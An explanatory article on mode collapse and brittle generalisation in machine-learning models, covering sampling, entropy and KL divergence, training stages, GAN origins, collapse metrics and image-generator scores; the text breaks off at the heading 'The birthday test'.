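# Mode collapse and brittle generalisation in trained models: definitions and measurement

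## Trained models as probability distributions

Mode collapse and brittle generalisation are two faults in trained machine-learning models. A model suffers from mode collapse when its outputs cover too little of the range they should. Its generalisation is brittle when it does well on familiar inputs but fails when they change in ways that shouldn't matter. Researchers first described mode collapse in image generators, but much of the current work on both faults concerns large language models.

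Jokes give a plain example of mode collapse. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked the early-2023 version of ChatGPT about a thousand times for a joke, using ten different wordings and starting a new conversation each time. Of the 1,008 jokes it returned, 917 were repetitions of the same 25 puns. The most frequent, which appeared 140 times, was about a scarecrow who wins an award for being outstanding in his field. Newer models show the same pattern. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to "Name a tree", eight times each, and 95% of the answers were "oak".

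Typing errors can expose brittle generalisation. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) show a maths question that a model no longer answers correctly (500) once it contains typos, whether in English, German or Russian. The models in that study are small (1 to 13 billion parameters), and even the lightest corruption put a typo in about one word in ten. Typos had less effect on a larger commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured a drop of roughly 2% from typos alone on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

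Both faults become easier to state once one treats the model as a probability distribution.

### From scores to sentences

A generative model defines a probability for every output it could produce. With some image generators, researchers can draw samples but cannot read off their probabilities. With a language model, they can do both, at least if they have access to its internal numbers.

It does so one token at a time, a token being a word, a part of a word or a single character. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function with the name softmax then turns the scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the probability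 of a whole text is the product of these steps. For an answer y of T tokens to a prompt x:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Early tokens therefore strongly affect which outputs are likely. If a model assigns a 98% probability to "Why" as the first word of a joke, all jokes that open differently have a combined probability of 2%. All but one of the 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT had the same question-and-answer form.

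Sampling means drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability. Most systems let the user adjust the probabilities first, most commonly through the temperature, T, which divides every score before the softmax (T here is not the length of the answer). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) uses a toy example of four candidate tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probabilities are as follows.

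| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and raising it spreads probability more evenly, but the tokens' ranking by probability stays the same. A temperature of zero would require dividing by zero, so software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes greedy decoding as a distribution with all its mass on one token.

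Two other adjustments remove the least likely tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. With k = 2 and temperature 1, it keeps only A and B, at 0.76 and 0.24. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) puts at 0.9 to 0.95 in normal use. With a threshold of 0.9, it keeps A, B and C in the toy case.

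Greedy decoding makes a model give the same answer to a prompt every time, even if its distribution is very broad. Repetition in a chatbot's answers is therefore weak evidence about the model unless one knows how the software drew them. Parikh requested a temperature of 1.0 throughout, but warns that not all the companies serving the models apply the requested setting.

### Modes and entropy

In elementary statistics, the mode is the single most probable value. The literature on mode collapse uses the word more loosely, for any region of outputs that holds much of a distribution's probability. For text, such a region is usually a group of answers with the same meaning. Jentzsch and Kersting, for example, counted the several wordings of "Why did the bicycle fall over? Because it was two-tired" as one pun. Their 1,008 jokes contained 348 different strings of text. Removing opening phrases and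 stray line breaks reduced these to 128, and after they merged rewordings of the same pun, 25 puns covered nine-tenths of the sample.

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a distribution is. It starts from surprisal, −log₂ p, which is the number of bits of surprise in an outcome of probability p. An outcome with probability one half carries 1 bit, and one with probability 1% carries 6.6. Entropy is the average surprisal over the distribution's own outcomes:

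H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four outcomes. The toy distribution has an entropy of 1.78 bits at temperature 2, 1.39 at temperature 1, 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and 0 under greedy decoding. For a real case, we can sort the answers to "Name a tree" into "oak" and "anything else". With a 95% to 5% split, the entropy is 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin.

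Entropy depends on what counts as an outcome. If a model tells only the scarecrow joke but words it in eight equally likely ways, its entropy is 3 bits when each distinct string of text counts as an outcome, and zero when all wordings of the same joke count as one outcome.

### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Entropy describes one distribution, and a claim of collapse needs two: the model's, and a target distribution that says how varied the outputs should be. Write p for the target and q for the model. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal when the outputs come from p but the probabilities come from q:

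H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log₂ q(y)

It is lowest when q matches p exactly, and it then equals the target's own entropy. Whatever remains above that floor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = H(p, q) − H(p) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)]

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Swapping the distributions can change its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If p is the target distribution and q is the model's, KL(p‖q) is usually called forward KL and KL(q‖p) reverse KL.

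Suppose the target distribution puts 1% of its probability on garbled text and splits the rest almost evenly between the scarecrow joke and a joke about a tomato. The model assigns almost no probability to the tomato joke.

| Output | Target p | Model q | Forward term, p log₂(p/q) | Reverse term, q log₂(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarecrow joke | 0.495 | 0.98 | −0.49 | 0.97 |
| Garbled text | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
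| Tomato joke | 0.495 | 0.01 | 2.79 | −0.06 |
| Total, in bits | | | 2.30 | 0.91 |

(The cross-entropy here is 3.37 bits and the target's entropy 1.07, which again gives 2.30.)

The two totals differ because forward and reverse KL weight each term differently. Forward KL weights the tomato joke by how often the target produces it, nearly half the time, and multiplies that by the log of a large ratio. Reverse KL weights it by how often the model produces it, which is hardly ever. If the model's probability for the tomato joke falls from 1% to 0.01% and the difference goes to the scarecrow joke, forward KL rises to 5.58 bits, while reverse KL rises only slightly, to 0.99. If the probability falls to zero, forward KL is infinite and reverse KL is still 0.99.

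The missing joke's own term in the reverse KL is zero, but the model has to put the lost probability somewhere, and moving it to the scarecrow joke produces the 0.99 bits. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that a model can collapse to a single mode under reverse KL without penalty.

Reverse KL penalises output that the target rarely produces. For example, a second model might give one third of its probability to each joke and one third to garbled text. Its forward KL is 0.51 bits, better than the single-joke model's 2.30, but its reverse KL is 1.31 bits, worse than the single-joke model's 0.91. Someone choosing by forward KL would therefore take the second model, which covers both jokes but produces garbled text a third of the time, while someone choosing by reverse KL would take the model that tells one joke cleanly.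 This is why forward KL is called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

### The stages of training

Training sets a model's probabilities, and today's language models go through several kinds of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete example, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and intermediate versions are public.

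Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing time. The model is trained on a large body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, to lower its cross-entropy on each next token. Cross-entropy is roughly the number of bits per token that a compression program would need if it used the model's predictions. Since the entropy of the text is fixed, lowering cross-entropy is the same as lowering forward KL from the text to the model, so pretraining heavily penalises missing modes. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy. Some base models are also trained on more than raw text. Before any fine-tuning, Olmo 3 had a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning.

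Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the cross-entropy loss from pretraining but trains the model to imitate example answers to prompts. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) write the objective as minimising the average of −log q(a | h), where h is the prompt plus the answer so far and a is the next token in the example. This still minimises forward KL, but the target is now the distribution of example answers. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert describes, uses about a million examples, mostly synthetic ones from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. If those models give a narrow range of answers, a model that imitates them perfectly will give an equally narrow range.

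Preference optimisation works from comparisons. People, or other models, judge which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgements and then adjust the language model to earn a high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and learns from the pairs themselves. Where SFT works token by token, both methods compare whole answers, and both include examples of what to avoid. Reward models are imperfect, so RLHF normally adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

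maximise: average reward − β × KL(model‖starting model)

A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The trained model is the first argument of the KL term, so this is reverse KL, which does little to protect a mode the model is losing. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward, the starting model and β together determine which distribution training aims at, and that switching to forward KL does not necessarily preserve variety, so the direction of the KL term cannot be assumed to explain a collapse.

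Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. Developers usually apply it after the other stages, though Ettinger and colleagues also applied it directly to the base model to isolate its effect. Developers do not always want variety at this stage. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL while training a small model on mathematics and got better results from reverse KL, probably because forward KL kept the entropy higher than was useful for the task.

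According to Lambert, commercial developers now train leading models over many rounds instead of running each stage once in order, and some recent recipes train several specialist models and then distil them into one. Outsiders can rarely tell which step changed the distribution, so studies that compare stages rely on open model families like Olmo 3.

### Distribution shift

Brittle generalisation concerns how a model behaves when the prompt changes. The training distribution is the distribution of inputs the model learned from, and the test distribution is the distribution of inputs used to evaluate it. Distribution shift is any difference between the training inputs and those the model receives later, in a test or in use. A model can score well on test questions from the same source as its training data and still do badly on inputs from elsewhere.

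A language model's training distribution is hard to define because each training stage has its own. Web text is full of misspellings, while curated example answers have fewer. Zhao and colleagues found that models handled typos based on real keyboard layouts better than random letter changes. They suggest that pretraining text may already contain such typos, in which case an ordinary typo is a smaller distribution shift than it looks.

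A model may score lower after a shift because the new inputs are harder, so a lower score alone does not show brittleness. To address part of this problem, Romanou and colleagues had human annotators and a language model check samples of their altered questions. In 99.8% of the cases judged, the question still contained all the information needed to answer it. This rules out missing information as the main cause of the lower scores, though a question full of typos may still be somewhat harder to read.

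## What counts as mode collapse

### The origin of the term

The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method for training image generators that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator, D, receives an image x and estimates the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. Both networks train on the same quantity:

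V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues liken the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

"Generative Adversarial Nets" proves that the generated distribution converges to the distribution of the training data if the networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator. Real training meets neither condition. The two networks take turns training, and in the paper's experiments each turn was a single update.

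The discriminator stays fixed during the generator's turn, and the second average in V scores each image separately, so no term in V penalises repetition. If the discriminator rates one image as more realistic than all others, the generator lowers V the most by producing that image for every z. The discriminator then learns to reject the image, the generator moves to another, and training can cycle through the modes without ever covering them all at once.

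Goodfellow and colleagues call mode collapse "the Helvetica scenario". If the generator trains too much between updates of the discriminator, it "collapses too many values of z to the same value of x" and loses the diversity of the data. Complete collapse is rare in practice, but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator may produce many pictures of the same dog from different angles.

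In *PacGAN*, Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) note that researchers use "mode collapse" to mean either that very different random inputs lead to the same image or that the generator misses part of the target distribution. An example of the second is a generator that never produces a lizard although the training pictures include lizards. Either can happen without the other. A generator that correctly simulates a fair coin must send half of its random inputs to "heads", so it has the first property but not the second. Lin and colleagues therefore define mode collapse by the outputs alone, which also makes their definition usable for language models.

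### Missing regions: (ε, δ)-collapse

Let P be the target distribution and Q the generator's. By Lin and colleagues' definition, P and Q show (ε, δ)-mode collapse, with ε smaller than δ, if there is some set of outputs S for which

P(S) ≥ δ and Q(S) ≤ ε

If lizards make up 10% of the target distribution P and 1% of the generated pictures Q, the pair shows (0.01, 0.1)-collapse. Lin and colleagues call the reverse case, where a set is common under Q and rare under P, "mode augmentation", and say that the GAN literature tends to call both mode collapse.

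Because S can be any set, researchers can apply the definition without deciding where one mode ends and the next begins, which is rarely feasible for images. But every mismatch then counts as some degree of collapse, because whenever P and Q differ, some set has more probability under P than under Q. A claim of (ε, δ)-collapse therefore means little without the values of ε and δ. The collapse is serious when ε is close to zero and δ is much larger.

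Lin and colleagues use a simple example to show that two generators can have the same total variation distance from a target but differ in mode collapse. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. The target is a number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. One generator draws evenly from between 0.2 and 1. The other covers the whole range but lands in the lower half only 30% of the time. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the target, but the first shows (0, 0.2)-collapse, while the second shows only (0.12, 0.2)-collapse.

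The difference appears in pairs of independent samples, for which the total variation distance rises to 0.36 for the generator with the gap but only to 0.24 for the lopsided one. PacGAN applies this idea by having the discriminator judge several images together. In a test with deliberately small networks on images with 1,000 known modes, judging images in pairs raised the average number of modes covered from 314 to 928.

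In language models, too, scoring answers one at a time cannot reveal collapse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs in which the reward rises and each collapsed answer scores well because it is good on its own.

### Too many repeats: the collision ratio

Skobelev and colleagues also work with pairs. They define the collision probability of a distribution as the probability that two answers, drawn independently for the same prompt, are identical:

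C(p) = Σ p(y)²

With K equally likely answers, C is 1/K. The inverse, 1/C, is therefore an effective number: it gives the number of equally likely answers that would collide equally often. To compare a model q with a target p, they take the ratio

R = C(q) / C(p)

A ratio R of 1 means that the model repeats itself as often as the target does. On this measure, a ratio above 1 counts as mode collapse and a ratio below 1 counts as over-dispersion. At R = 2, the model has half the target's effective number of answers.

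Suppose a question has four equally likely answers under the target, and a model strongly prefers one of them.

| | Target | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Answers B, C and D, each | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Collision probability | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Effective number | 4 | 1.37 |

The collision ratio is 0.73 / 0.25 = 2.92. For Lin and colleagues' definition, S can be the set of B, C and D, which has probability 0.75 under the target and 0.15 under the model, so the pair shows (0.15, 0.75)-collapse.

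The two definitions agree here, but they can disagree because the collision ratio R measures only how widely a model spreads its answers, not whether they are the right ones. If we swap the columns, so that the target prefers A and the model spreads its answers evenly, R falls to 0.34, which is clear over-dispersion. But A now has probability 0.85 under the target and 0.25 under the model, which is (0.25, 0.85)-collapse. If the target gives A a probability of 0.85 and the model gives that probability to B, R is exactly 1, even though the model hardly ever produces A.

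Long answers almost never match word for word. For these, Skobelev and colleagues replace "identical" with a similarity score between 0 and 1, and C becomes the average similarity of two answers. (The Vendi Score, which also starts from similarities, gives a different effective number.)

#### Why the ratio can go either way

Supervised fine-tuning works from a limited sample of the target, and Skobelev and colleagues derive what this does to R. Imagine fine-tuning the same model many times, each time on a fresh sample. Let b be the bias, meaning the average fitted distribution minus the target. The expected ratio is then

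E[R] = 1 + [variance + Σ b(y)² + 2 Σ p(y) b(y)] / C(p)

where the variance is the total variation in the fitted probabilities from run to run. The variance and the squared bias can never be negative, so they always push towards collapse. The last term compares the bias with the target and can have either sign.

In the four-answer example, if every run produces the model in the table, the variance and the last term are zero and the squared bias is 0.48, so R is 1 + 0.48 / 0.25 = 2.92. If each run instead puts 0.85 on an answer picked at random, the average over runs matches the target, so the bias is zero. But R is still 2.92 for each run, entirely because of the variance. With the table's columns swapped, the squared bias is again 0.48, but the last term is −0.96, so R is below 1.

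Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the error:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The KL divergence here is forward KL, measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). In the example the gap is 0.48 and the bound is 0.95. Since supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL, a model that comes close enough to its target must repeat itself about as often as the target does.

The bound is of little use for long answers, however, because KL divergence adds up over tokens and the bound is informative only while the total stays below one nat. For a 200-token program, that allows an average of 0.005 nats per token. The bound also gives no guarantee when a model is trained towards something other than the target. Preference optimisation, for instance, trains the model towards a distribution that depends on the reward, and more data won't necessarily close the gap between that distribution and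 human answers.

#### Three experiments

Skobelev and colleagues first trained small models on two artificial languages whose exact probabilities they could compute. For each language they trained 10,000 models, 100 at each of 100 training-set sizes. In one setting, the models started from random weights and spread their probability widely, with an average R of 0.24. They were still over-dispersed after training on the smallest datasets, but had collapsed at most dataset sizes. In the other setting, the models had first learned to favour 32 common tokens, and R started at 5.24. After fine-tuning on the smallest datasets it was still 4.53, mostly because of variance between runs. The starting point affected how R changed but did not determine whether it ended above or below 1. The two settings also differed in language and model size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the starting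 point.

The second experiment used real people's answers to the US General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, and asked for one of the listed answers. The target was the answers given by at least 60 real respondents who fit that description. In the third experiment, the same models wrote Python programs for contest problems, and the target was the programs that human contestants had submitted successfully. The similarity score compared the structure of two programs and ignored names and formatting.

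The table gives the median collision ratio before and after fine-tuning on the full data.

| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | Election Studies | Python programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 | 1.64 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 | 0.74 → 0.92 |
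| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 | 0.84 → 1.00 |

On the surveys, three of the four models were clearly collapsed before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples was enough to bring the spread of every model's answers within 10% of the human level. Fine-tuning on less data could do harm. Qwen3.5 2B's ratio on the General Social Survey started almost exactly at 1, rose to 2.22 with small datasets, and came back down with larger ones. Fine-tuning also brought the distribution of the models' answers closer to that of human answers, and the median total variation distance between them fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. The ratios stayed close to 1 when Skobelev and colleagues compared the models with respondents held out of training.

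On the programs, both Qwen models began over-dispersed, with ratios below 1, and moved up towards 1 after fine-tuning. The evidence for that starting point is weaker than the survey results because the ratio covers only outputs that Python can parse. Before fine-tuning, these were 43% of the smaller model's programs and 13.5% of the larger one's. Of the two, only the larger model wrote out its reasoning by default. Still, when Skobelev and colleagues compared the same problems before and after fine-tuning, all four medians moved closer to 1.

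These results are evidence against the view that language models are inherently too uniform. However, the models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the results depend on training with a large sample of the desired answers.

### The choice of target

A collision ratio requires a target, and for many prompts it is unclear what the target should be. For example, a model might give the same answer to a prompt every time.

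| Prompt | Target distribution | C of the target | R of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 17 + 25? | The one correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Flip a coin | Heads and tails, half each | 0.5 | 2 |
| Tell me a joke | 100 equally suitable jokes | 0.01 | 100 |
| Do you favour the death penalty? | A population split 60 to 40 | 0.52 | 1.92 |

For the sum, we want repetition, and any variation would be over-dispersion. R would be 1 even if the model always gave the same wrong answer. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by sorting prompts into eight types, each with its own definition of a meaningful difference. Two solutions to a maths problem, for example, may differ in method but not in the final answer.

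A coin with a known bias has an undisputed target, so failure is easy to measure. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to produce a 0 or a 1 with a stated probability, 100 times for each of 101 probabilities. When the prompt stated only the probability of a 1, the observed frequency was off by 25 percentage points on average. When it stated both probabilities, the average error was about 12 points. The model was much better at judging which coin had produced a set of flips than at producing such flips itself. Not all of the errors in frequency are collapse, because a model that should produce a 1 in 10% of cases but does so in 30% is over-dispersed.

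With jokes, the number of suitable answers depends on what counts as a different joke. Jain and colleagues count differences in creative elements such as plot and genre, but not changes of vocabulary alone. Their criterion matches ordinary judgement fairly well. When 11 people judged whether pairs of answers differed meaningfully and another 11 applied the criterion for the type of task, the two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. Even with this criterion, a model's jokes could be compared with the jokes people tell, the jokes a base model would produce or all jokes that fit the request. Parikh's 95% for "oak" raises the same problem, since people probably name a narrower range of trees than exists. A model that gives a narrow range of answers by default may still be able to give others on request.

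The death penalty question has at least three defensible targets. A researcher who simulates a national survey wants the 60–40 split. One who simulates a particular group, as Skobelev and colleagues did, wants that group's split, which may be very different. A chatbot developer may want every user to receive the same balanced summary, in which case identical answers are correct. The right target depends on what the model is for, so no measurement can determine it.

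Two papers on RLVR measure diversity only among correct answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) counts the effective number of different valid solutions and compares it with the number before training. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) uses one minus the collision probability among correct solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 20% of the time and by geometry 20% of the time, and otherwise fails. If training raises both methods to 45%, the model becomes more reliable and still uses both methods equally. If training instead raises algebra to 88% and cuts geometry to 2%, the success rate is also 90%, but the effective number of methods drops from 2 to about 1.05. A measure over all outputs could show a loss of diversity in both cases.

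### Consistency and breadth

A theoretical result appears to show that some mode collapse is unavoidable. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) study a generator that learns from examples of valid strings. A "language", K, is the infinite set of all valid strings, which one can think of as all true statements. The generator's designer knows only that K belongs to some countable collection of candidate languages. The generator sees more and more strings drawn at random from K, and it should do two things:

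- Consistency: the probability that it can output anything invalid, or merely repeat a training example, goes to zero.
- Breadth: the probability that it can output every valid string it has not yet seen goes to one. A generator without breadth suffers from mode collapse in Kalavasis and colleagues' sense.

A collection of languages is "identifiable in the limit" if some procedure, given enough examples, eventually settles on the right language for good. They proved that for any collection without this property, no generator in a very broad class achieves both consistency and breadth. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that consistency alone is always possible.

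The difficulty arises, for example, when K is either the set of all whole numbers or that set with one number removed. After any finite number of examples, some numbers have not appeared, and any of them could be the excluded number or could still appear later. Positive examples therefore never settle which set K is. Yet a generator must include all the unseen numbers to have breadth if K is the full set, and must leave out the excluded number to be consistent if there is one.

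The general proof is by contradiction. If a consistent generator had breadth, its outputs and training examples would together eventually make up exactly K. One could then identify K among the candidates by testing which strings the generator can produce, which is impossible by assumption. This test requires that a computer can decide whether the generator can produce a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a computer can do so for every system that writes one token at a time, including language models. Later work reached similar results without this requirement.

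Breadth in this sense is very demanding. In the example with whole numbers, a generator could leave out only the smallest number it has not yet seen. It would eventually make no errors and would lack at most one number at any moment, yet it would count as collapsed. Researchers have since turned to weaker notions. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) measures breadth as density, roughly the share of K's strings that the generator covers as one goes down a fixed list of them. On this measure, a generator can always cover half of K and eventually stop making errors. No better guarantee is possible, and in the worst case the generator must still leave local gaps. Allowing errors does not always help, since *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a collection for which no amount of invalid output yields any density. By contrast, *A Theory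 of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds that requiring timely output makes validity and breadth conflict again, and that occasional invalid output resolves the conflict.

The theorem has little bearing on actual chatbots. A language model that samples from its full softmax gives every possible string some probability, so by these definitions it has perfect breadth and is inconsistent. A model that answers "oak" 95% of the time would not count as collapsed, because other trees remain possible. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* defines collapse by concentration for this reason. The theorem also describes a limit of unlimited data and does not quantify how much a given model must omit or invent. It assumes, too, that the generator sees only valid strings. If the generator also sees invalid examples, it can achieve consistency and breadth together for every countable collection. Kalavasis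 and colleagues take this as support for training on human feedback, which includes examples of what to avoid. Their argument concerns what such feedback makes possible and does not show that existing methods preserve diversity.

### Related faults

Overfitting means that a model matches its training examples closely but does badly on new examples from the same source. Memorisation means that it reproduces training examples. An image generator that has learned 1,000 training pictures by heart and returns each equally often has memorised its data and overfits. Measured against the training set, however, it has a collision ratio of 1 and no missing modes, whereas a severely collapsed generator no longer reproduces most of its training data. Measured against the much wider range of pictures from which the 1,000 came, the memorising generator does count as collapsed, so here too one has to name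 the target. *Stability as a Liability* (2026) argues that stable training concentrates almost all of a model's probability on its training examples. It calls the result "strict mode collapse" without specifying the target, although "memorisation" would be the more usual word.

Model collapse is a separate problem, in which models degrade over successive generations as each learns from the outputs of earlier ones. It can lead to mode collapse through chance alone. An output with a probability of 1% is absent from a sample of 100 outputs 37% of the time. If the next model learns only from such a sample, it may never produce that output, and later generations cannot recover it. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) treats this shrinking of variance as the core of model collapse, but researchers also use the term for other kinds of damage. *Context Collapse* (2026)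 reports that Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions, among them a rising error rate, the loss of rare cases and the appearance of data unlike anything real. Only one of the definitions it lists, the loss or blurring of real modes, is sometimes called mode collapse. Mode collapse can also occur in models that never trained on another model's outputs, such as the early GANs.

A repetition loop occurs when a model writes the same phrase over and over within a single text. In *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026) count these loops as mode collapse, along with a gradual loss of variety during long texts. They trace both to the model's internal states becoming confined to a small region as the text goes on. Their remedy acts on those states and keeps text usable at an entropy of 0.8 nats per token, whereas ordinary sampling tends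 to break down near 2.0. Repetition across conversations may well have a related mechanism, but it is a different observation. A model can tell the same well-formed joke in every conversation without ever looping, and one that gets stuck on a different phrase each time can have a low collision probability across conversations.

*Evaluation Blindness* broadens the term in a different way, describing mode collapse as a loss of both diversity and generalisation. It lists robustness to paraphrase among the properties that decline. Because such a definition ties mode collapse to brittle generalisation, no experiment could find one without the other.

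## Detecting missing modes in image generators

To test an image generator for mode collapse, researchers usually treat its training images as the target distribution. A GAN doesn't compute the probability of an image, so they have to work from samples. Most of the standard measures date from 2016 to 2020, when GANs were the leading image generators, and each misses some kinds of collapse.

### Counting known modes

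The simplest test uses artificial data with known modes. Lin and colleagues trained GANs on points scattered tightly around 8 centres on a ring or 25 centres on a grid. They drew 2,500 points from each generator and counted the centres it reached. An ordinary GAN reached 6.3 of 8 and 17.3 of 25 on average. With a discriminator that judged four samples together, the same GAN reached 7.8 and 24.8. On the ring, 98% of the ordinary GAN's points lay close to a centre, so inspecting points individually would not have revealed the missing modes.

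Stacked MNIST applies the same idea to images. Each picture combines three random handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 modes. A trained classifier identifies the digits in each generated picture. *VEEGAN* (2017) reports 99 modes for an ordinary GAN. Lin and colleagues found 79 when they ran the test themselves, and all 1,000 in every trial when they used a discriminator that judged images in pairs. They generated 26,000 pictures per run, enough for each mode to appear about 26 times, so chance cannot explain the missing modes.

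The number of modes a GAN covers can depend on the size of its networks, so a count from one set-up does not describe GANs in general. In another set of runs, doubling the discriminator from a quarter to half the size of the generator raised the ordinary GAN's count from 79 to 488. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) reports that ordinary GANs of reasonable size covered all 1,000 modes.

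A count also gives a mode that appears once the same weight as one that appears a thousand times, so Lin and colleagues measured the reverse KL divergence between the distribution of generated modes and a uniform distribution over all 1,000 as well. The divergence was 4.50 for the GAN with 79 modes. If the GAN had produced those 79 equally often, the divergence would have been ln(1000/79), or about 2.5 nats, so it produced some of them much more often than others.

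### Scores from a classifier

Ordinary photographs come with no list of modes. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, used a classifier as a substitute. Their Inception Score relies on Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection:

IS = exp(average over generated images x of KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y)))

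Here p(y | x) is the classifier's distribution over classes for one image, and p(y) is the average of these distributions over all generated images. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) shows that the logarithm of the score equals H(y) − H(y | x). The score is therefore high when the classifier assigns high probability to one class for each image and those classes vary across images. The score ranges from 1 to 1,000.

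A generator that always returns the same picture of a dog gets an Inception Score of 1. One that returns a single perfect picture for each of 1,000 classes scores 1,000, although it has collapsed completely within every class. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) and *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) both point out that one good picture per class is enough for the maximum score.

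The Inception Score is calculated without real images, so a generator scores higher for spreading its output evenly over ImageNet's classes, whatever it was trained on. Real ImageNet photographs score only about 64, but Barratt and Sharma altered a GAN's pictures until they scored 900, without making them look any more natural.

Heusel and colleagues proposed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to bring the real images back in. It takes the activations of a late layer of Inception as a list of features for each image, and summarises the features of the generated images by their mean m and covariance C, and those of the real images by m_w and C_w. Treating both sets as Gaussian (bell-shaped), the distance is

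FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. With a single feature the formula reduces to (m − m_w)² + (s − s_w)², where s and s_w are the standard deviations.

Suppose the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 on that feature. A generator with the right mean has an FID of 1 if its standard deviation is 1, which is too little variety, or 3, which is too much. A generator with the right variety also has an FID of 1 if its images are all shifted by 1, perhaps because they are blurred. The Gaussian assumption hides other errors. If the real images form two separate clusters and the generated images form a single broad cluster between them, the means and covariances can match exactly, and the FID is then zero.

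*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) shows the ambiguity in practice with two GANs trained on handwritten digits, both with an FID of 49. One produces clear digits but leaves out some of the ten, while the other produces all ten poorly.

### The birthday test

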